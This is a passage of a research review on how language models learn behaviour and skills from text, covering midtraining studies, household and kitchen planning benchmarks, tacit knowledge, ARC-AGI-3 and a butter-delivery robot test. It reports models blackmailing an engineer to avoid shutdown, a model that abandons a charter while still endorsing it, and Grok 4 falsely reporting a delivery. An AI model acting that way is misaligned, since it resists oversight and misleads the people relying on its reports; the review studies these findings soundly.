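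Anthropic obtained a more favourable result two months later. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. They tested for misconduct in scenarios where a model with access to tools could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller test, 14 million tokens of stories also reduced misconduct, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail or similar temptations. The paper reports that the improvements persisted through reinforcement learning.

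They explain this by a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and hardly ever involved tools. When the model met a dilemma while using tools, it fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In one of these scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. This result fits both their explanation and the persona selection model. Stories about admirable AI systems change the expectation that the model falls back on.

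The OpenAI and Anthropic studies used different documents, models and post-training, so their disagreement has several possible causes. They agree about blackmail, where stories of well-behaved AI also helped in OpenAI's test. Elsewhere, the content of the documents may explain some of the difference, because OpenAI used stories about particular choices, while Anthropic also used documents that explained principles and described a whole character.

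Kutasov and colleagues found that in chat data, too, explaining the reasons for good behaviour reduced misconduct much more than showing the behaviour alone. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the test reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on just three million tokens of advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well.

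### When examples point the other way

Descriptions can also affect what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) tested how robust this effect is in models of up to 110 billion parameters.

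One experiment used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew to maximize profit. Each model then trained on 8,192 assignments in which both policies led to the same crew. When tested on assignments where the policies led to different crews, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about clerks who did so, and maximized profit 92% of the time if it had read about clerks who did that. Each version had read roughly 190 million tokens of documents.

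The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that only the opposite policy would make. The charter model went from following the charter 90% of the time to 13%, and the profit model went from maximizing profit 92% of the time to 46%.

Bayes' rule suggests why so few examples can have such a large effect. For a learner choosing between the two policies,

P(charter | examples) / P(profit | examples) = P(charter) / P(profit) × the product of P(example | charter) / P(example | profit) over all the examples.

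When both policies choose the same crew, the ratio is 1, so even thousands of such examples don't change the odds set by the documents. Suppose a clerk who follows the charter would mistakenly pick the profitable crew in 1 of 100 conflicts, and a clerk who maximizes profit would pick it in 99. Each conflicting example then divides the odds in favour of the charter by 99, and three divide them by almost a million. A neural network does not follow this rule exactly, but the 164 examples were the only ones in the fine-tuning data that distinguished the policies.

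On this view, a model that had read about the charter was right to abandon it. The result is still a warning, because real post-training data contain mistakes, including rewards for behaviour developers didn't intend. Talking to a model might not reveal the change, because the model that had switched to pursuing profit discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as the one that still followed it.

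The effect of reading about the charter also depended on the method of later training. In another model, Gemma 4 26B, this reading raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on example answers, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignment without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it, and then chose the profitable crew anyway.

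Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover. This time the examples all followed the charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. Reading documents about the whole charter raised the largest model's use of the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. Many of the documents contained worked cases of clerks applying these two clauses. When the researchers replaced those documents with an equal amount of general description, the improvement shrank in both models.

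So examples in the documents produced part of the effect that might seem to come from description. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they expect that AI companies have better methods that are not public.

### Describing a learned behaviour

Conversely, a model trained on examples of a behaviour can learn to describe it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which it always took the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The training data contained no words like "risk" or "risk-seeking". When asked afterwards to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold" 54% of the time and otherwise mostly "aggressive" or "reckless". A model trained to take the safer options answered "cautious" every time.

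They call this behavioural self-awareness, meaning only that the model describes its own policy accurately without seeing examples of it in the prompt. At first, when asked about a friend called Lucy, the model tended to call her risk-seeking too. Training had apparently made it more likely to attribute risky choices to people in general. The researchers then added training questions about six other people, with ordinary answers, and the model learned to distinguish its own attitude to risk from other people's, including people who did not appear in the new data.

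In a more complicated test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on conversations from a game in which one player tries to make the other say a secret word without mentioning it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, but the model picked it out of a list of 100 words with over 90% accuracy. It was less accurate on questions about its goal, though still well above the baseline.

They also trained versions whose secret word depended on a signal in the user's message. These models gave a probability of 0.95 that their behaviour depended on some unusual feature of the message, compared with 0.75 for models trained on the same conversations with the signal unrelated to the word. But they could not name the signal that went with a given word. Similarly, Berglund and colleagues had found that a model that had learned that a certain man was mayor of a town did not become more likely to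 give his name when asked who the mayor was.

Betley and colleagues studied only these two kinds of task. Their results show that a model can connect words for a behaviour with the behaviour itself, and it would also need that connection to act on a description. The connection may be easier to make for "cautious", which the training data link with many kinds of careful behaviour, than for the steps of an unfamiliar procedure.

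### Dispositions and skills

Most of these tests ask for a single reply or a choice between a few options. Even in the blackmail scenarios, the difficult action consists of writing a threatening message, which any capable model can do. The experiments therefore measure whether a model is disposed to do something that is already within its abilities. Berglund and colleagues suggest separating their scores into two parts, roughly as follows:

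P(success) ≈ P(the model applies the description) × P(the model can do the task when told to)

If a model gives the right calling code 80% of the time when the prompt asks for it, and applies what it has read about Aardvark 25% of the time, it will succeed about 20% of the time (0.8 × 0.25). Paraphrases and extra documents can raise the chance that it applies the description. For a task it cannot do even when asked, such as one that requires a physical skill, its success rate stays close to zero unless the documents also teach the task.

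The secret-word game shows that instructions can be less effective than practice. GPT-4o already had the language skills to play, and the researchers explained the rules in the prompt and let it plan in private. After training on winning games, it beat the same opponent more often than it had with those instructions. The winning games contained something about steering a conversation that the instructions left out.

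Baines and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model can learn a skill by reading. They invented a programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They trained three models, of 12 to 110 billion parameters, on up to 200 million tokens of documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on a few hundred to about a thousand chat examples. Most of the examples were programs that used four of the language's rules. Four other rules appeared only in the documents.

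The models got better at using the four rules in the examples. Their use of the other four declined during fine-tuning at every model size, although they had read about all eight. The examples may have taught them that programs in this language look like ordinary Python with only four changes. The rules are small changes to a language the models already knew well, so they should be much easier to learn from a written account than a difficult skill would be.

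## What written instructions leave out

The rule "end every line with two semicolons" contains everything a programmer needs to follow it, but "take the milk out of the fridge" leaves out much of what a robot needs. People can follow it because they already know that they have to open the fridge first, how tightly to hold a carton, and what to do if it slips. A model that learned from text written for people with this knowledge can produce a correct instruction that still fails when a machine carries it out.

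### Levels of detail

Somebody who asks for a glass of milk states only a goal. The robot, or the software that controls it, has to get the rest from somewhere:

| Level | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A glass of milk for the guest | The request |
| Steps | Take out the milk, pour a glass, carry it to the table | Ordinary writing about kitchens |
| Permitted actions | "open fridge", "grab milk" | The documentation of one robot or simulator |
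| Preconditions | Before "grab milk", the fridge is open and the gripper is empty | Seldom written out for people |
| Positions and forces | How far below the cap to grip, and how hard | Sensors and recordings of movement |
| Signs of failure | The carton tilts, or weighs almost nothing | Experience, and some accounts of mishaps |
| Recovery | Grip again lower down, or look for another carton | Experience, and some accounts of mishaps |

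A plan can list the right steps and still fail because it omits details needed to carry them out. Some of these details can't be written down in advance. The instruction "Open the fridge before you take the milk" applies in nearly every kitchen, but the carton's position varies, so a robot has to find it with its sensors. Text written beforehand could at most describe how the robot's movements should depend on what its sensors register.

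### Correct plans and executable plans

The early VirtualHome experiments by Huang and colleagues measured two of these levels separately. A program was correct if people judged its steps sufficient for the task. It was executable if the simulator recognised every step and each step's preconditions were met when the program reached it. A program can be executable without being correct, for example if it just sends the robot wandering around the house.

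The researchers ran the plans in seven simulated homes. Of the plans written by Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, 18% were executable and 65% were correct. The researchers raised the executable share to 79% with three changes. They replaced each phrase with the nearest permitted action. They put that action into the prompt before the model wrote the next step, so the plan continued from something the robot could do. They also began the prompt with an example of a similar task, such as shaving when the task was to apply lotion. The replacement mattered most, since without it only 31% of the plans were executable.

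Every step in the new plans came from the permitted list, so any that still failed presumably failed because the home was in the wrong state for one of the steps. Correctness fell to 55%. The program that chose the nearest action handled compound phrases such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, and it sometimes ended a plan early because VirtualHome had no action close enough to what the model had written.

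Human raters approved of 78% of GPT-3's unaltered plans but only 70% of plans that other people had written. This doesn't show that GPT-3 knew more about housework, because the people had to build their plans from a fixed vocabulary, while the model could write freely. Raters could also overlook missing steps that they would have filled in without thinking. A smaller model's whole plan for "Go to sleep" was "Go to bed", and Huang and colleagues suspect that plans like this got some undeserved approval.

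The researchers also tested whether better instructions would help. They added a person's description of how to do the task to the prompt, for example to walk to the home office, turn on the light, grab a book, sit down and start to read. They compared each plan with a human-written program by finding the longest series of steps that appeared in both in the same order. As a share of the longer program, this overlap rose from 25% to 33% for Codex and from 24% to 31% for GPT-3. This was a considerable gain, since two people's programs for the same task never overlapped by more than 49%. But executability stayed at 79% for Codex and rose only from 73% to 74% for GPT-3. The descriptions gave the models more detail about what to do, but people had written them for readers who did not need to be told about preconditions.

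### What later models achieve

Nobody seems to have repeated this test exactly. Later tests mostly count a plan as successful only if it achieves the goal when the simulator runs it, which is stricter than checking whether the plan can be executed.

Missing preconditions remained a common fault two years later. In *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), models sometimes failed to track that the person in the simulation was sitting or lying down, so they left out standing up before the next action. GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 36% of cases in BEHAVIOR, another household simulator.

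Small models still do much worse as the required detail increases. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) tested two models with seven billion parameters on VirtualHome tasks. They succeeded 41% and 58% of the time when they only had to divide a task into subgoals, but 14% and 32% of the time when they had to write the sequence of actions. A method that compared several answers raised the success rates for action sequences to 33% and 36%.

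*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gave larger models a harder test, with 100 cooking tasks from the instruction websites wikiHow and Instructables, set in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. The tasks take about 27 actions on average. The simulator tracks things that VirtualHome does not, such as whether raw chicken has touched a chopping board. Lu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. An immediate failure stops the plan, as when the robot tries to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. A latent failure lets the plan continue, but the result is spoiled or unsafe, as when the robot cuts salad on a board that has touched raw chicken or leaves the oven on.

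| Model | Plans with no failure | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 66% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 74% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 85% | 29% |

A model could receive these scores and still get most of each plan right. If it chose each of 27 actions correctly with probability 0.93, and its errors were independent, it would complete a plan without an error with probability 0.93²⁷ ≈ 0.14. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

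Many of the immediate failures happened because the simulated cook can hold only one object at a time, a limit that no cookbook would mention. The models often had it pick up an egg while it was holding a bowl. Recipe writers assume that their readers have two hands. Some latent failures also involved steps that recipes rarely include, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking it.

### Why writers omit the details

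*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) showed that people can write about events far out of proportion to how often they happen. In about a trillion words from the web, "murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". The United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006, but web writers mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

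They call this mismatch reporting bias and attribute it to how people communicate. Writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, and choose what readers will find interesting. Hardly anyone writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it." Some knowledge is so basic that people learn it by handling things before they can talk, for example that they can't grab something out of reach.

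Reporting bias affects the levels of the milk example differently. Writers have little reason to mention a fridge that opened normally, but may well mention one that was locked or empty, or a carton that burst on the floor. Text may therefore describe dramatic failures more often than ordinary successes. Small corrections, such as gripping a wet carton more tightly, are too trivial to report even when they are unusual.

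Developers can pay people to write down the obvious, but this only partly works, because reporting bias is not the only problem. VirtualHome collected programs that were meant to list every step. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier check of 100 of these programs, in which people found all the necessary steps in only 64, although the simulator's limited vocabulary may explain some of the gaps.

Other knowledge is hard to write down even for someone who wants to. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit, and wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may have an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi argued that even when people teach such skills, every lesson leaves a gap that the pupil has to bridge by his own intelligent effort. If he succeeds, he has discovered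 something the teacher could not tell him.

A pupil on a bicycle can learn what the instructions leave out because he feels himself tipping over and tries again. A language model trained only on text has the teacher's words but can't practice on a bicycle. Polanyi's argument is about what people can put into words, so it doesn't rule out recording a skill in some other way. Robot recordings, for example, capture joint angles that the operator could never have listed. But Polanyi warned that studies of movement are always incomplete, because a person who has learned each fragment of a skill still has to discover how to coordinate them.

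### Building a laser from published papers

The sociologist Harry Collins studied experts who had strong reasons to follow written instructions well. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later members of five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that had a working laser, or had taken on someone from it.

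Tacit knowledge was only part of the reason. Some authors deliberately held back details. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves that you have done the work but never enables anyone else to do it. In other cases the builders did not know which details mattered, so written instructions could include too much detail in one place and too little in another. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found electrodes of that shape impossible to make. But a British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

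Collins did not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible, since a laboratory might reinvent it with no papers at all. His sample was small, but it consisted of physicists with well-equipped laboratories, so ignorance of the basics can't explain their failures. Collins (2001) later listed other fields in which researchers have found that tacit knowledge matters, including veterinary surgery and biological procedures.

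### Novices in a biology laboratory

A language model that answers questions might help people fill the gaps in written instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked on laboratory tasks without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

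Four of the 77 people with language models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models having cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

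Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further in the tasks they did not finish. After seeing the main result, the researchers chose to pool all the tasks, and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. The trial doesn't show how much newer models would help, or what people with more practice using them could achieve.

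Some of the trial's evidence fits Polanyi's account. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey manual skills better than text does. But cell culture also depends on such skills, and both groups did much better at it than the researchers had expected. Participants had unlimited attempts, so some may have learned by practice what nobody had told them. In another task, the models often gave wrong specifics, so missing detail was not the only fault in their advice.

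### Working out what is missing

One objection is that a capable model doesn't need complete instructions because it can infer the missing steps. Text does contain indirect evidence of the obvious. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the writer expected it to break. A complaint that somebody left the fridge open implies that fridges are normally closed. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that earlier language models did recover some of these common but unspoken facts. However, the models overestimated how likely very rare events were, which made that part of reporting bias worse.

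The kitchen tests suggest that current models know more than they use. Lu and colleagues tried several ways of getting better plans from GPT-5.4:

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Prompt with examples of latent failures | 1.06 | 0.64 | 32% |
| Model reviews its finished plan against a checklist | 1.22 | 0.40 | 35% |
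| Model predicts the effects of each action and checks for hazards before choosing it | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |
| Model sees the result of each action before choosing the next (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

When the model checked each action before choosing it, the share of plans with no failure quadrupled. The model received no information from the kitchen, so it must already have been able to work out many of the missing steps. Some of the help came from the researchers, whose checklist for reviewing a plan named food safety and appliance safety. Weaker models gained little. Llama 3.3 70B produced at most one plan in 100 with no failure under either kind of checking.

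By contrast, feedback from the simulated kitchen almost eliminated immediate failures, because the simulator rejected impossible actions and the model could try others. But latent failures became more common. Nothing happens when a robot puts lettuce on a contaminated board, so the model got no feedback on that mistake, and the extra actions it took to correct other mistakes created more chances to contaminate something.

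A system can discover an action's preconditions by experiment if failures are visible. *CausGround* (2026) describes a program that collects attempts at an action under varied conditions, for example with the fridge open and closed. It keeps the conditions that consistently separate success from failure, and records what each successful action changes. It can then reason backwards from the goal. To put something in the fridge, the robot needs the fridge to be open, and the action "open fridge" has that effect. The program also stores exceptions for particular objects, so it could record that one fridge has a child lock.

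Given this information, models that planned from images of VirtualHome completed 53.3% of tasks on average, up from 24.9%. For one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, success on the longest tasks rose from 12% to 44%. The models' parameters did not change, so the improvement came from detail that they had lacked or had not used. That detail came from trying the actions, which is easier in a simulated kitchen than in a real one.

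### Asking someone

A model could also ask a person. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues gave their models that option, so their results may underestimate what a robot could do with its owner's help.

Deciding when to ask is itself a problem of missing knowledge. Suppose that a failed attempt wastes 30 minutes and a question takes one minute of somebody's time. If p is the probability that a missing detail will cause a failure, and the answer would prevent it, asking saves time on average when

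p × 30 > 1,

which means when p is above about 3%. A model that estimates p from text may get it badly wrong, because writers report burst cartons and leave out the ordinary difficulties. Nor can it ask about a precondition that it has not thought of.

People who understand a subject well ask useful questions. Collins describes an American laboratory working from an unusually complete article on the laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Its members first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. After the call, they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

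But the person who answers has to know what matters. One laser in Collins's study worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which laser builders at the time considered insignificant, so nobody would have thought to mention it over the telephone. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory recognised its importance only because of his previous experience.

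## Tests in software, unfamiliar games and robots

A program must include every step the computer carries out, while a recipe can leave many steps to the cook. If language models fail because their training text leaves out details, they should do best where the written command is the whole action, and worst where they have to specify physical movements that people rarely write down. Tests in software, games and robotics broadly fit this prediction, but other differences between these domains could also explain the results.

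| Domain | What the model writes | What existing text records | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Code or a command | Complete programs, in the form that a computer runs | Often an error message or a failed test |
| Unfamiliar games | A key press or the position of a click | Other games, but not the rules of this one | A change in the next grid, or no change |
| Robot with high-level commands | A distance to drive or a point on a map | Ordinary accounts of homes and errands | A camera image or a person's message |
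| Robot arm or legs | Movements of a gripper, or forces at the joints | Very little at this level of detail | A dropped object or a fall |

### Software

Published code is an unusual kind of text because it describes a behaviour and can also carry it out. When a scaffold runs a command to delete a file, for example, the command already contains everything the computer needs. A program fails if the programmer leaves out an obvious step, so reporting bias has little effect on finished code. It probably has more effect on accounts of how the code was written, because programmers publish the working version and seldom record the time they spent reading files and trying things that failed. Those unrecorded steps are much of what a coding agent has to do.

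Feedback partly makes up for this gap. Error messages are text, and programmers have discussed many of them in online forums. An agent can also easily restore the previous version of a file and try again, whereas a robot cannot undo dropping a carton of milk.

By September 2026, several companies' models performed similarly on coding tests. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each scored 67. An index score does not show how often a model finishes a long job without help. Progress within software was also uneven, since Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test of scientific programming in Python.

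Text matches action less completely when a model operates a computer through its screen. A manual may include the instruction to click "Save" but not the button's position on a particular screen, so the model has to find the button in an image. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model as the world's best at using a computer. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, operated a computer to win a randomised challenge in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. A single win can't establish a success rate, and the training data may have included a good deal about the first *Slay the Spire*.

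### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to test how well models cope with situations that their training data do not cover. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, without instructions. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but the model has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning.

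The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied on ideas people learn very early, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. They also checked that random play would almost never complete any level after the first, so a model can't get far by luck.

The scoring combines completion with efficiency. If a strong but typical human player needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a actions, the model's score for that level is

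S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human player therefore gets 25% for the level, and one that does not complete it gets nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as the human player, would score about 6.7%.

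The best model at the test's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The first levels alone, which the designers deliberately made easy, were worth more than ten times Claude's score.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them completed. The foundation can therefore state that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not complete them all. OpenAI later estimated from the logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

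The foundation then examined 160 attempts by two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often noticed what a single action did but failed to work out how it helped them win. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth action that one key rotated a container and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern.

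The models also mistook the new games for famous ones, such as *Tetris*, *Sokoban* and *Pong*. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and wasted actions testing that theory. One might expect this mistake from a predictor trained on far more text about *Breakout* than about games with unknown rules.

Winning a level did not always correct the mistake. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions with a plan based on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The plan worked because the level left enough room for error. The model kept the same theory on the second level and never recovered.

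### Memory and the rise in scores

The low scores were partly due to ARC Prize's scaffold, which it calls a harness. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models did so badly in this harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind those moves. When the record grew longer than 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

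Without changing the model's parameters, OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its earlier reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. As in the game of twenty questions that Shanahan and colleagues described, the agent relied on text outside the network to keep to its plan, and the original scaffold had been deleting much of that text.

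ARC Prize has since used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on 55 unpublished games. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the no-reasoning setting.

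News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness. As TNW pointed out, the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, Astra's score with that same harness. Better memory in the scaffold can't account for this rise, which is still very large. The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much the scaffold can add to the same model.

Other developers' models soon reached similar scores. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. These figures should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness. The page also lists scores on the games of 2.6% for Inkling 2 Small and 72.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, although both models solved 96.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1,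 an older test without interaction.

Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. But its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It wrote down positions, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which records a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to fight, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. So it turned an unfamiliar game into a software problem, and its training data probably contained many examples of those.

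### Preparing for the test

High scores on unfamiliar games would be weaker evidence that models can adapt if developers had trained them on similar games. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened, deliberately or by accident, with the two earlier versions of its test. Those versions consist of puzzles in which a player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of these puzzles, the private test may contain little that is new to the model.

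The puzzles represent each colour by a digit, but the test prompt did not explain the code or name the test. The foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. This strongly suggests that the model had seen such puzzles in training, though it does not show that Google set out to raise the score.

For the new test, the foundation published 25 of its 135 games and kept the rest private. It made the private games harder and gave them rules that overlap little with those of the public ones. This matters because a harness built after seeing some games may not help on others. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game where it had previously scored zero, but on another game it scored zero with or without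 the harness.

ARC Prize also does not count results from scaffolds built for the test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet distinguishes these scaffolds from general settings available to every customer, which he considers fair. Both settings that OpenAI turned on are general ones.

These rules make it unlikely that Astra succeeded by memorising the public games, but they don't exclude the possibility that it was trained on thousands of invented games in the same format. The designers acknowledge this danger and promise only to discount it as far as possible. ARC Prize does not report what Astra was trained on, so Astra's result could come from a general improvement in learning new rules, practice on similar games, or both.

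*ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a domain when the underlying model has enough knowledge of it and the domain gives exact feedback about whether an answer is correct. Human reasoning, it argues, does not depend on knowledge of the domain. The games do give exact feedback, since a player either completes a level or doesn't. Models were not supposed to have enough knowledge of the games, but within six months one was completing most of them.

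The theory may have been too pessimistic about how far models can go beyond familiar examples. Alternatively, training may have supplied the missing coverage, perhaps by teaching a method of investigation. The small network that Lampinen and colleagues trained had never seen one variable influence another in a particular way, but it had seen many examples of how to find such influences. Similarly, a model trained on many invented games could have learned how to investigate a game without having seen the rules of the one it was tested on. The method would still be useful outside the test if it worked on unfamiliar software or machines, which a developer could check.

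Some people who say that models can't go far beyond their training data accept that a model can combine familiar ideas in new ways, as a person can picture a pink piano on a ski slope. They doubt that it could develop a body of new concepts, each depending on the last, as people did in inventing mathematics. Most people need weeks of work, beyond reading a textbook, before they can use an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. On this view, the important question is whether a large group of models could invent new sciences over centuries with no further human writing to learn from.

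ARC-AGI-3 does not test that claim. Its games combine a few ideas that small children have, and the median successful attempt by a human tester took about eight minutes. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. But the result counts against the weaker claim that a model can act well only in situations whose rules it has already read about.

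### A robot that delivers butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test a language model's judgement in a physical setting, separately from motor control. The task was to deliver butter inside a building using a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms. The model chose commands such as driving a certain distance, turning, going to a point on a map, taking a photograph and sending a message. Conventional software avoided obstacles and planned routes.

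They divided the delivery into five parts, tested each part and the whole job, and gave each model five attempts per test. Three people also operated the robot through a web page, with the same tools as the models and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
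| Work out which package contains butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Carry out the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the six models, at 40%, and the people averaged 95%. With five attempts per task, a score of 20% is one success, so small differences between the models mean little. The large differences between the tasks are harder to attribute to chance. No model detected the missing customer in any attempt.

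The models failed at this because they did not infer that the situation called for taking a photograph and sending a message, though they could do both. Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and set off for its charging dock six seconds later, before anybody could have picked it up. Written instructions for an errand would seldom mention waiting, because people take it for granted. The missing detail was social, so more detail about movement would not have helped.

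Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in three of its five attempts at planning a long route, one of the better results, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line to the target, through walls, and failed attempts to reach them sometimes left the robot around the corner and closer to its goal. However, the scoring also penalised some reasonable caution. While looking for the butter, Claude suspected the right bag, tried to get a better view, lost its way and gave no answer. The researchers counted this as a failure, although they point out that seeking more information is often better than guessing.

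The models also lacked information about their own body. During testing, a model drove the wheeled robot down stairs. It started to avoid stairs once it was told in the prompt that it had wheels, but the researchers doubt that a developer could list every such limit for a more complicated machine. Even a model with information about the danger could drive over the edge while moving closer to photograph it.

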